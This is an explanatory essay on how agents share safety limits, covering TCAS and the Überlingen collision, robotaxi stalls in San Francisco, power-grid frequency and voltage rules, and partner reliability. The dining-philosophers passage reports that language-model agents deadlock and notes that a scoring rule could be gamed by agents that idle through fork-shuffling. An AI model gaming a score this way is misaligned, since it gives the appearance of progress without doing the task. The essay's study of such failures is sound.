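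3. At 35 seconds, TCAS compares a climb with a descent and picks the one that gives more vertical separation. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's height if it can get enough separation without doing so.
4. It sends the other aircraft a message that rules out the same direction. If one aircraft has chosen to climb, the other's TCAS can then choose only a descent.
5. Each TCAS checks for such a message before choosing. One aircraft usually detects the danger slightly earlier, and the other takes the direction that is left.
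6. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

The address is a number unique to each aircraft, so this tie-break always produces an answer. Having the aircraft with the higher number give way is arbitrary, but the rule works because every TCAS applies it the same way.

TCAS is designed for pilots to respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. That moves each aircraft about 700 feet in the time available, so they end up about 1,400 feet apart if both pilots comply. If one pilot stays level, the gap is still about 700 feet, more than the 600-foot target at this height. But if that pilot moves in the same direction as the other at the same rate, there may be no gap.

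### The Überlingen collision

This happened over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

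| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The crew starts descending just as TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew complies |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent by radio |
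| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU found that the crew had not considered that the Boeing was very likely receiving the opposite advice.

The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller, or if both had followed TCAS. The controller had not told the Boeing to descend, so it would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below. Under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed and the Boeing would have descended. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

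The controller had no automatic display of TCAS advisories and missed the Boeing crew's radio report, which overlapped with a call on another frequency. A colleague was resting, as managers had allowed for years on quiet nights, so the controller was working two screens and two frequencies alone. The visual collision warning was off during maintenance. In Karlsruhe, another controller saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

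### One order of authority

According to the BFU, the rules on TCAS in 2002 were incomplete and partly contradictory. Three months after the collision, it recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller contradicts it. The booklet on SKYbrary gives American pilots the same rule. They may depart from it if following the advisory would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft and are certain they can stay clear of it, but they must not manoeuvre against the advisory.

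Once a crew reports that it is following a TCAS advisory, the controller must not contradict it and is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others. The controller becomes responsible again when, for example, the aircraft is back at its assigned height.

It makes sense for pilots to follow TCAS over the controller when a collision is seconds away. TCAS updates every second and coordinates both aircraft, whereas the controller at Überlingen was directing only one. The BFU later recommended that Swiss en-route radar screens update at least every 8 seconds, which is still slow when a collision is 35 seconds away.

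However, warnings about wind shear or the ground take priority over TCAS voice alerts. TCAS gives no climb or descend advice below about 1,000 feet, and it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

Even a clear rule doesn't guarantee that every pilot will comply. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) describes an update designed partly for this. If a pilot disregards the advice and two aircraft at nearly the same height end up climbing or descending together, Version 7.1 can detect this and reverse the advice. In an encounter like Überlingen, it could tell the Boeing's crew to climb and the Tupolev's to descend, which the Tupolev was already doing. The TCAS on the aircraft with the lower address starts the reversal, and the other follows. The advice can be reversed only once in an encounter between two equipped aircraft, so a pilot who starts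 complying with the original advice too late could still defeat the reversal.

The other failure came from an ambiguous phrase. The TCAS instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some did so faster. Version 7.1 replaced it with "level off, level off".

### A safe place to wait

An agent that defers also needs a fallback state, in case the answer is late or never comes. A delivery robot on a wide pavement can stop and wait there for an hour. An airliner can circle while it has fuel, but circling doesn't help when a collision is seconds away, so TCAS has to give each crew an instruction to follow immediately.

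A car can wait safely in a parking space, but not on a level crossing. A fallback state also has to last at least as long as the agent may need to stay in it. After the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, dozens of robotaxis got stuck in traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

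The agent also has to start moving towards its fallback state early enough to reach it in time. Suppose a car is 50 metres from a junction, travelling at 10 m/s, and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it can drive on for 37.5 metres, or 3.75 seconds, while it waits for permission to cross. If no answer has come by then, it must brake.

*A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) builds this deadline into a controller. An agent switches to a backup manoeuvre when the predicted time to a collision falls to a critical value, and returns to normal only when the time is at least twice that value. If two agents have at most a 1% chance of reaching the critical value, and the backup works at least 95% of the time, the chance of a collision is at most 0.05%.

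The proof assumes that the backup manoeuvre does not endanger a third agent. Agents also often need to agree on their backup manoeuvres in advance. If every aircraft's backup were to descend, two of them could repeat the Überlingen collision even with no controller involved.

### When everyone gives way

If every agent gives way, none moves. Suppose four cars reach a crossroads at once, one on each road, and the rule is to give way to the car on the right. Each driver has a car on the right, so all four wait. Even a rule that decides who gives way in every pair of agents can create a circle like this, in which each agent waits for the next. Ranking all the agents in a single list, as TCAS could do with its addresses, prevents this.

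Chance can also break a tie. If two robots meet at a doorway, each can flip a coin to decide whether to go or wait. Half the time, exactly one goes. Otherwise they try again, and the chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is about 3%. This works for slow robots that can stop when both start forward, but aircraft have no time for repeated attempts.

Agents built on language models get stuck too. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested them on the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on their left and keeps it, nobody can eat.

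When the agents acted at the same time, the five models deadlocked in 25% to 90% of runs, while an agent that picked random moves deadlocked in only 13%. Taking turns solved the problem for most models, but groups of Claude Opus 4.5 agents still deadlocked in 60% of 20 runs. They spent about 36% of their moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the runs that timed out, they mostly alternated between waiting and trying to take forks that were not free, and none of them put a fork down.

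Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried several ways to break the deadlock with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked in 90% of runs when all the agents acted at once. These methods are much older than the models, which newer ones have since replaced.

| Change | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% | 0.56 |
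| Random waits before picking up a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered the left | 0% | 0.73 |

The fixed order took one paragraph of instructions and produced the most meals. Three rounds of messages also worked, but needed four to five times as many calls to the model. Random waiting prevented deadlock but wasted a lot of time.

A test that counts only deadlocks can miss agents that make no progress. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) describes a scoring rule under which a group can earn 1 point for an episode in which nobody eats, as long as it avoids deadlock and penalties for idling. A group might earn that point by repeatedly picking up forks and putting them down.

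### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. The cars also sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go.

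In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a surge of requests for confirmation, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages. These figures do not give a failure rate, because one car could cross many junctions or stop several times, and Waymo's account leaves out how many requests the cars made.

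The stopped cars created a new problem for other road users. At a hearing in March 2026, a city supervisor described fire trucks and buses stuck behind them (Frances Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxi during December power outage*, 2026). Waymo had told the state regulator in January that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

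People trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times, and that emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) recorded that the city and Waymo agreed they were relying too much on emergency crews to remove disabled cars.

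A queue like this can build up quickly. Suppose ten people can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. They can easily handle the 5 requests a minute that arrive on an ordinary day. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Cutting requests by a third would have prevented the queue.

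Staffing for the average day fails here because the same power cut makes every car uncertain at once, so the requests arrive together. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called what happened an "operational management failure".

Staff may answer promptly and still not free the cars if they answer in the wrong order. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean releasing particular cars first. A person who handles each car separately may confirm that one can go while another is still parked across its path.

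During the outage, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It later began giving the whole fleet more information about regional outages so that cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for emergency crews. Fewer requests should shorten the queues, but the cars then depend more on their own decisions and on other drivers taking turns.

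The Fourth of July jam had a different cause, so it doesn't show whether these changes worked. But it led San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, to ask California for statewide robotaxi standards for emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Do AI agents ask when they should?

An agent can also ask too few questions, or ask about the wrong things. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this by giving agents programming and database tasks that lack essential information, along with a tool for asking a person.

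| Model | Questions per database task | Questions per programming task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Only 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions were about missing information, and they covered 49% of the gaps. Given three attempts, it solved 24% of the tasks. It also used up to five times as much text as other models because it explored at length before answering. The GPT models were quick and overconfident, while Gemini tended to ask too many questions on database tasks. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of whether it knows when to ask. These models date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

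Each question also takes time from a person whom other agents may need. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. At each step, an agent can search its records for the missing information or do work that does not depend on that information. It can also send a question and carry on while it waits. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

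Searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure, because the answer may not be in the records at all. Let p be the chance that it is there, and α the chance that one search finds it if so. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p·α·(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p·(1 − α)^k)

If p and α are both 50%, the first search has a 25% chance of success. This drops to 17% after one failure, 10% after two and 6% after three.

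An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask a person early. Searching takes time away from that work, but the agent can keep working while the person answers. The best order for answering questions depends on everything in the queue, so ranking each agent's question separately doesn't always produce it. Wang, Liu and Wang's method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its combined penalty for delay, searches, interruptions and the person's time was on average 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

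They assume that every answer is correct and that a late answer is worse than a prompt one but still usable. That is reasonable for a purchasing agent, their main example. But a car approaching a dark junction must start braking by a certain point, even if the delay itself would matter little.

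## Many devices on one electricity grid

The San Francisco power cut stopped many robotaxis at once because they all met the same problem and followed the same rule. Devices on an electricity grid always risk reacting all at once, because they all respond to the same frequency.

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators have to match what people use from moment to moment. If they supply too much, their turbines speed up and the frequency of the alternating current rises above its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America). If they supply too little, the frequency falls. The frequency is almost the same across a whole interconnected grid, so an oven in Lisbon and a wind farm in Poland both affect it.

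Voltage varies from place to place. In Germany it must stay within 10% of its nominal value at the customer's connection, according to the German economics ministry (BMWi) page *Grid-related ancillary services*. Operators adjust voltage partly with reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without delivering any net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

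Keeping frequency and voltage within their allowed ranges is a coupled constraint. A household's solar inverter, which converts the panels' direct current to alternating current, can change its output by a few kilowatts on a grid that carries hundreds of millions of kilowatts.

### Droop control

Generators have long shared the work of holding the frequency without sending each other messages. Under droop control, each one measures the frequency f and changes its output in proportion to the error:

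change in output = −K · (f − 50)

K is the number of megawatts the generator adds for each hertz that the frequency falls. Engineers usually state it as a percentage, the "droop", which is the change in frequency that would move the generator through its whole output range. On a 50 Hz grid, a droop of 4% is 2 hertz, so a 600 MW generator has a K of 300 MW per hertz and a 300 MW generator has a K of 150 MW per hertz.

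Suppose these two generators share a small grid with a third, which fails while supplying 90 MW. The frequency falls by some amount x until the other two have made up the loss:

300x + 150x = 90, so x = 0.2 Hz

| | Frequency settles at | Large generator adds | Small generator adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can respond | 49.8 Hz | 60 MW | 30 MW |
| Small generator is already at full output | 49.7 Hz | 90 MW | 0 MW |

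Each generator contributes in proportion to its size. If a small generator cannot contribute, the frequency keeps falling until a large one has made up for all the lost power. Robots that each take an equal share of a barrier condition do not have this backup.

Droop control leaves the frequency slightly low. A central controller then raises the generators' targets over the next few minutes to bring it back to 50 Hz. The generators can't safely do this on their own, because their meters never agree exactly. If the large generator's meter reads 0.01 Hz too high and both generators keep adjusting until their own meters read 50 Hz, the large one will keep cutting its output and the small one will keep raising its output until one of them reaches a limit. Under droop control, the same error shifts the large generator's output by 3 MW at most.

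### The 50.2 Hz problem

German solar inverters used to respond to frequency much more abruptly. According to Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006 made plants on the low-voltage network switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This did no harm while solar power was negligible, since switching off a few megawatts helps when there is a surplus of power. By 2012, Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, roughly 70% of it on the low-voltage network.

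BMWi estimates that around 9 GW of capacity could have shut down at once, while the reserves on the European grid could cover a sudden loss of 3 GW. Döring gives a worst case of 14 GW. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006.

Suppose every device works exactly as the rules require, and a surplus of 1 GW pushes the frequency to 50.2 Hz on a sunny day. Then 9 GW of solar power disconnects, taking the grid from a 1 GW surplus to an 8 GW shortfall, which is 5 GW more than the reserves can cover. The frequency drops, perhaps as far as 49.5 Hz. BMWi warns that at that point, wind farms, biomass plants and other small generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would also have shut down.

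FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German forum on grid technology, estimated that about 315,000 solar systems needed new settings, at a cost of €65 million to €175 million. The remedy became law in July 2012 with the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), an ordinance that set an order of preference:

1. If the inverter can do it, set it to reduce its output gradually as the frequency rises.
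2. Otherwise, give it one of 16 cut-off frequencies between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz, chosen so that the affected capacity in each region is spread evenly across them.
3. If even that would mean replacing the inverter, leave it alone.

If all 9 GW were spread evenly over the 16 cut-offs, each would disconnect about 0.56 GW. A surplus of 1 GW would then trigger the first two cut-offs, at 50.25 and 50.30 Hz, and the frequency would stop rising. Each inverter still switches off completely, but together they approximate droop control. To keep inverters from switching on and off repeatedly, the ordinance requires them to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting.

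Systems over 10 kilowatts needed their new settings by the end of 2014, and pv Europe reports that the work is complete. Gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018, according to Clean Energy Wire.

### Virginia's data centres

A grid can also lose demand suddenly. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic switches cut the line off within a fraction of a second and then tried to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves, but this one persisted. NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, reports six faults in 82 seconds in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Each lasted less than 0.07 seconds and cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

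Data centres have batteries for such dips, and most can return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some switch to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three in a minute, and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. In Virginia, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand then left the grid at once. The data centres' own equipment caused the entire loss of about 1,500 MW.

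A single data centre can reasonably treat three dips in a minute as a sign that the grid may be about to fail, but here one broken line caused all three. If the switches had stopped after their first attempt to reconnect it, there would have been only two dips, too few to trigger a typical counter. NERC now advises grid companies to consider sensitive loads when they set up automatic reconnection.

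The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and the voltage to 107% of normal, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which supply reactive power. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes a much larger loss two years later, when about 3,800 MW left the grid after a fault on another Virginia line. It was the largest such loss that PJM, which operates the grid there, had recorded.

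This time the demand left the grid in two waves. Preliminary figures from Dominion, the local utility, show that 2,970 MW left first and 1,099 MW followed 67 seconds later. These add up to slightly more than PJM's total. PJM attributes the second wave to high voltage caused by the first. Dominion's timeline also shows that the broken line was reconnected and failed again about ten seconds before the second wave, so another voltage dip may have contributed.

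### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a series of disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal lost all 5,900 MW. The cascade took about 90 seconds, and restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel. The panel found that many factors had interacted, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and differences in voltage regulation. Generators in Spain also cut their output rapidly or disconnected. The voltage rose quickly, which led more generators to disconnect.

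Losing a generator can raise the voltage in two ways. If the generator was absorbing reactive power, that absorption stops. Its loss can also leave nearby lines more lightly loaded, and lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Other generators may then reach the voltage at which their protection disconnects them. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, that blackout was the first in the continental European grid in which disconnections cascaded while the voltage rose.

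Manufacturers' data showed that many inverters in small solar systems also disconnected because of high voltage during certain periods that day, according to an Enlit article reposted by World Game Workshop. The panel noted that these systems can be exposed to high voltage even when voltage on the transmission grid is within limits.

People disagree about who or what was to blame. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* reports that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants, but that the government and some experts reject the claim that these policies exposed the grid to a blackout. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026). Industry associations quoted by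 Strategic Energy (2025) blamed the rules, which they said had not allowed renewables to help control voltage.

These views conflict less than they seem to. If the rules kept renewable plants from controlling voltage, a grid running largely on them could have too little voltage control even though the plants were technically able to provide it. It would still be unclear whether regulators, the grid operator or the power companies should have dealt with the shortage.

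### How caution spreads a disturbance

A device that disconnects to protect itself is using worst-case play for its own equipment, which stays safe whatever the grid does next. But disconnecting does not keep the grid within its limits, and it may bring other devices closer to disconnecting.

Suppose five power plants disconnect at 108%, 109%, 110%, 111% and 112% of normal voltage, respectively, and a disturbance pushes the voltage to 108%. How many plants disconnect depends on how much each disconnection raises the voltage.

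| Rise for each lost plant | Voltage | Plants lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 108% → 108.5% | 1 |
| 1.5 points | 108% → 109.5% → 111% → 114% → 115.5% | 5 |

Staggered cut-offs don't keep the plants in the second row connected. They worked for German solar power because switching off some inverters during a surplus brings the frequency back towards normal, so the only danger was switching off too many. Here, each plant that disconnects pushes the voltage further from normal, so staggering helps only if each step is too small to trigger the next. But if every plant could tolerate one more percentage point, none would disconnect in either case.

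An agent's fallback state must therefore stay safe when every other agent uses it at the same time. Data centres that together draw thousands of megawatts can't all switch to their generators at once unnoticed, even though a single data centre can.

A data centre's owner has reason to disconnect, because the owner pays for damaged servers and lost work, while the cost of a blackout falls mostly on others. Devices also should not stay connected whatever happens, since a burnt-out transformer or generator may be unavailable for months. The practical question is how much disturbance the equipment can withstand. PJM quoted its own Emanuel Bernabeu as saying of the data centres in the 2026 event, "we feel they are disconnecting too early".

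### Ride-through rules

A ride-through rule lists the disturbances that a device must tolerate without disconnecting. Like responsibility-sensitive safety, it depends on mutual promises. The device stays connected through short disturbances and, in return, relies on the grid operator to clear faults quickly.

Texas adopted such a rule for large data centres and cryptocurrency mines in July 2026. The *PUCT Report* (2026) by ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, sets out how long these facilities must stay connected at each voltage level.

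| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | May disconnect |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

During a deep voltage dip, a site may draw less power from the grid, but it must generally return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. All six dips in Virginia in 2024 were short enough that this rule would have required a site to ride through them.

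The rule also restricts the counters that caused most of that loss. A site may not disconnect just because it has counted a certain number of dips that it was required to ride through. If its equipment needs a counter, the site must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds (Virginia had six in 82 seconds).

The requirements exempt sites that were already running by 14 November 2025 and many that had signed their connection agreements by then, although ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) says these sites may have to cut their consumption at times. Until 2028, the requirements also let sites disconnect to protect sensitive equipment if the voltage stays above 108% for five seconds. PJM attributes the second wave in Virginia to high voltage, so this exception leaves some of that risk in place.

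An industry representative put the cost of compliance at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. At that price, a 100 MW site would pay $50 million to $100 million. Opponents also argue that ERCOT has no authority to regulate retail customers.

The rest of the United States has moved more slowly. In May 2026, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) told grid companies to take seven steps, such as collecting better models of data centres and installing fault recorders. The companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for not taking the steps. In July, an order from the federal energy regulator, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), gave NERC until the end of the year to propose mandatory standards.

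NERC filed its proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The draft described in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. This first phase covers connection requirements and data for computer models. Wharton expects minimum ride-through requirements to follow in 2027.

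In November, PJM (2026) asked the federal regulator to approve its own ride-through rules, to take effect on 16 January 2027. Existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 GW of large data centres and similar loads, and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. It says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if the sites had followed them.

### Spreading responses out

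Devices can also cause trouble by reconnecting or starting up together. Suppose 100,000 electric cars start charging at 7 kilowatts when a cheap night rate begins at midnight. Demand jumps by 700 MW within seconds, about half the size of the 2024 loss in Virginia. If each charger instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, demand rises by about 70 MW a minute, which generators can follow. Britain's 2021 smart charging regulations require a random delay like this.

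Better software in each car does not remove the problem. If the cars' charging agents all use the same price forecast and find the same cheapest minute, they will all choose it.

Random settings work well for large numbers of small devices. If 315,000 equally sized inverters each picked one of 16 cut-offs at random, each cut-off would get about 19,700 inverters, usually give or take about 140. Random settings are much less reliable for a few large sites. If four data centres each pick one of four reconnection times at random, there is a 91% chance that at least two pick the same one. A grid operator should therefore assign times to large sites and limit how quickly each may increase its demand.

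### Export limits that change through the day

Household solar panels can overload a local transformer or raise the voltage along a street. Network companies have usually prevented this with a fixed limit on how much each home may export, set low enough for the worst day of the year. A dynamic operating envelope replaces this with a limit that the company recalculates as conditions change. In its simplest form, the procedure is as follows:

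1. Forecast the demand and the state of the local network for the next interval, which may be as short as five minutes.
2. Find the largest export limits that keep every line, transformer and voltage within bounds if all the homes use them fully.
3. Send each home its limit, which its inverter then enforces.

Suppose 20 homes with solar panels share a transformer that can carry 50 kilowatts (kW) back to the wider grid. Their exports can also supply the other homes on the street. If those homes use D kilowatts, the equal limit for each solar home is

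limit = (50 + D) / 20

| | Demand from the other homes | Export limit per solar home |
|---|---|---|
| Mild spring Sunday | 10 kW | 3 kW |
| Ordinary weekday | 50 kW | 5 kW |
| Hot afternoon | 110 kW | 8 kW |

A fixed limit would have to be 3 kW all year. The changing limit is no higher than 3 kW on the spring Sunday but allows much more on other days. In effect, the network company has turned the coupled constraint into a private limit for each home.

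Australia, where more than four million homes and small businesses have rooftop solar, has put this into practice. In South Australia, the network company SA Power Networks has offered new solar customers a choice between a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW and a flexible one that varies between 1.5 and 10 kW. Suppose a home has 7 kW to spare for four hours around midday. Under the fixed limit, it can export 6 kilowatt-hours. If the flexible limit is 10 kW for three and a half of those hours and 1.5 kW for the last half hour, it can export about 25 kilowatt-hours.

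The extra exports use up spare capacity that used to cover forecast errors. On the hot afternoon in the example, the 20 solar homes export 160 kW, the other homes use 110 kW, and the transformer carries the remaining 50 kW, which is its limit. If the other homes use only 90 kW because the forecast was wrong, the transformer carries 70 kW. Under a fixed limit of 3 kW per home, the solar homes would have exported only 60 kW, so the same error would not have overloaded the transformer. Network companies can keep a margin for such errors, but a larger margin means lower export limits.

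The limits also protect the network only if homes comply. On the spring Sunday, one home that ignores its 3 kW limit and exports 10 kW raises the flow through the transformer from 50 kW to 57 kW. If an inverter loses its connection to the network company, it should fall back to a limit that is safe on the worst day. In South Australia, that limit is 1.5 kW.

The calculation sometimes has to cover homes exporting less than their limits, as well as the case in which every home exports its maximum. Many streets have a three-phase supply, with different homes connected to different phases, and exports on one phase can lower the voltage on another. A home that exports less than its limit may therefore leave a neighbour's voltage too high.

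New limits can also make many homes change their exports at the same time. If 20,000 homes have their export limits raised from 1.5 to 10 kW at noon, their total exports could jump by as much as 170 MW, so inverters should move to a new limit gradually.

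## Choosing among the four responses and changing course

An agent can switch between dispositions and has to choose the one that suits the situation. The same car can keep its full stopping distance on an open road, rely on red lights in town, take turns where two queues merge, and give way at a junction. The agent also has to switch when a partner turns out to be less reliable than the agent assumed.

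### Six questions in order

Designers can make the choice by asking six questions:

1. Can the agent keep the limit whatever the others do? If not, skip the next question.
2. Can it afford to? If so, it should use worst-case play and stop here.
3. Could anyone undo a breach? The answer sets how small the chance of one has to be.
4. How likely is each partner to comply? If the chance of a breach is small enough, the agent can rely on them.
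5. Is there time to communicate? If so, it can negotiate, or ask a coordinator or a person.
6. Is there a safe fallback state? If so, it can wait there and defer.

Suppose A shares the ten-unit line with B, which can draw up to 8 units. A is charging a car that needs either 2 units for twelve hours or 6 units for four. If the owner leaves in the morning, A can draw 2 units all night and ignore B. If the owner leaves in four hours, A has to draw 6, which is safe only while B draws 4 or less.

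The owners might accept an overload on one evening in a hundred if it just trips a breaker that someone can reset in a minute, but only one in a million if it would burn out a buried cable. If B keeps to 4 units on 95% of evenings, it is not reliable enough in either case. But A has time to ask B for an agreement, and it can safely draw 2 units while it waits for the answer.

The agent should know whether it has a fallback state before it starts to negotiate, even though that response comes last in the list, because a partner may never reply. It should also ask the questions early, while there is still time to discuss the answers. A driver two metres behind a lorry doesn't have that time.

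### How reliable partners have to be

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how self-driving cars can prepare for uncertain events and expresses the safety requirement in terms of probability. The limit must hold throughout with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk someone has decided to tolerate.

This gives a simple rule for reliance. Let p be the chance that a partner complies, and q the chance that the agent cannot correct the problem in time if the partner doesn't. The agent may rely on the partner if

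(1 − p)·q ≤ ε

If ε is 1% and A cannot react to B, q is 1 and B must comply at least 99% of the time. If A watches the load and cuts its own draw in time nine times out of ten, q is 0.1 and B needs to comply only 90% of the time. It may therefore be easier to make A react faster than to find a more reliable partner. If ε is zero and A cannot be sure of correcting a lapse, A needs a partner that is certain to comply.

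Suppose A shares the line with ten small devices instead of B. Each has agreed to draw half a unit but could draw a whole one. If all ten comply, they use 5 units and A can draw the other 5. If A does so and cannot react, a single lapse overloads the line. If each device complies 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten comply is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the line overloads 9.6% of the time. To reduce overloads to 1%, each device would have to comply 99.9% of the time.

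A could also leave some slack by drawing 4 units instead of 5. The line can then take two lapses at once, and the chance of three or more is only 0.011%. This makes an overload about 800 times less likely, but only if the devices lapse independently. The table shows what happens if they don't, with each device still complying 99% of the time. In the middle row, a shared fault makes all ten lapse together 0.5% of the time, and the remaining lapses are independent.

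| How the devices fail | Overloads if A draws 5 | Overloads if A draws 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9.6% | 0.011% |
| Half from a shared fault | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Always together | 1% | 1% |

If A needs every device to comply, it is better off when they fail together, because the same number of lapses then happens on fewer occasions. But shared faults make slack nearly useless. If the devices always fail together, A is no safer drawing 4 units instead of 5, and would have to draw none to be safe. German solar inverters and San Francisco's robotaxis had this problem. A should therefore find out whether the devices share software, a supplier or a price forecast before it treats them as ten separate risks.

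The tolerated risk also has to cover the whole period the owners care about. If A accepts a 1% chance of an overload every evening, the chance of at least one overload over a year is 97%.

It is hard to show that a partner is reliable enough. A device that complies 99% of the time has a 5% chance of going 300 evenings without a lapse, so A needs a clean record about that long to support a figure of 99%. A figure of 99.9% requires about 3,000 evenings, and even that record is weak evidence of how the device will behave in a heatwave if none of those evenings was hot.

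Software that guesses intentions has the same difficulty. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a car that treats another driver's intention as settled once it is 95% sure. If the car makes ten independent judgements at that level, there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. They warn that the car's next actions are only as good as those estimates.

### Taking a small risk to start cooperation

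A new partner has no track record, and two agents that each wait for proof that the other will cooperate may never start. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) studies how an agent can begin cooperating without leaving itself open to exploitation.

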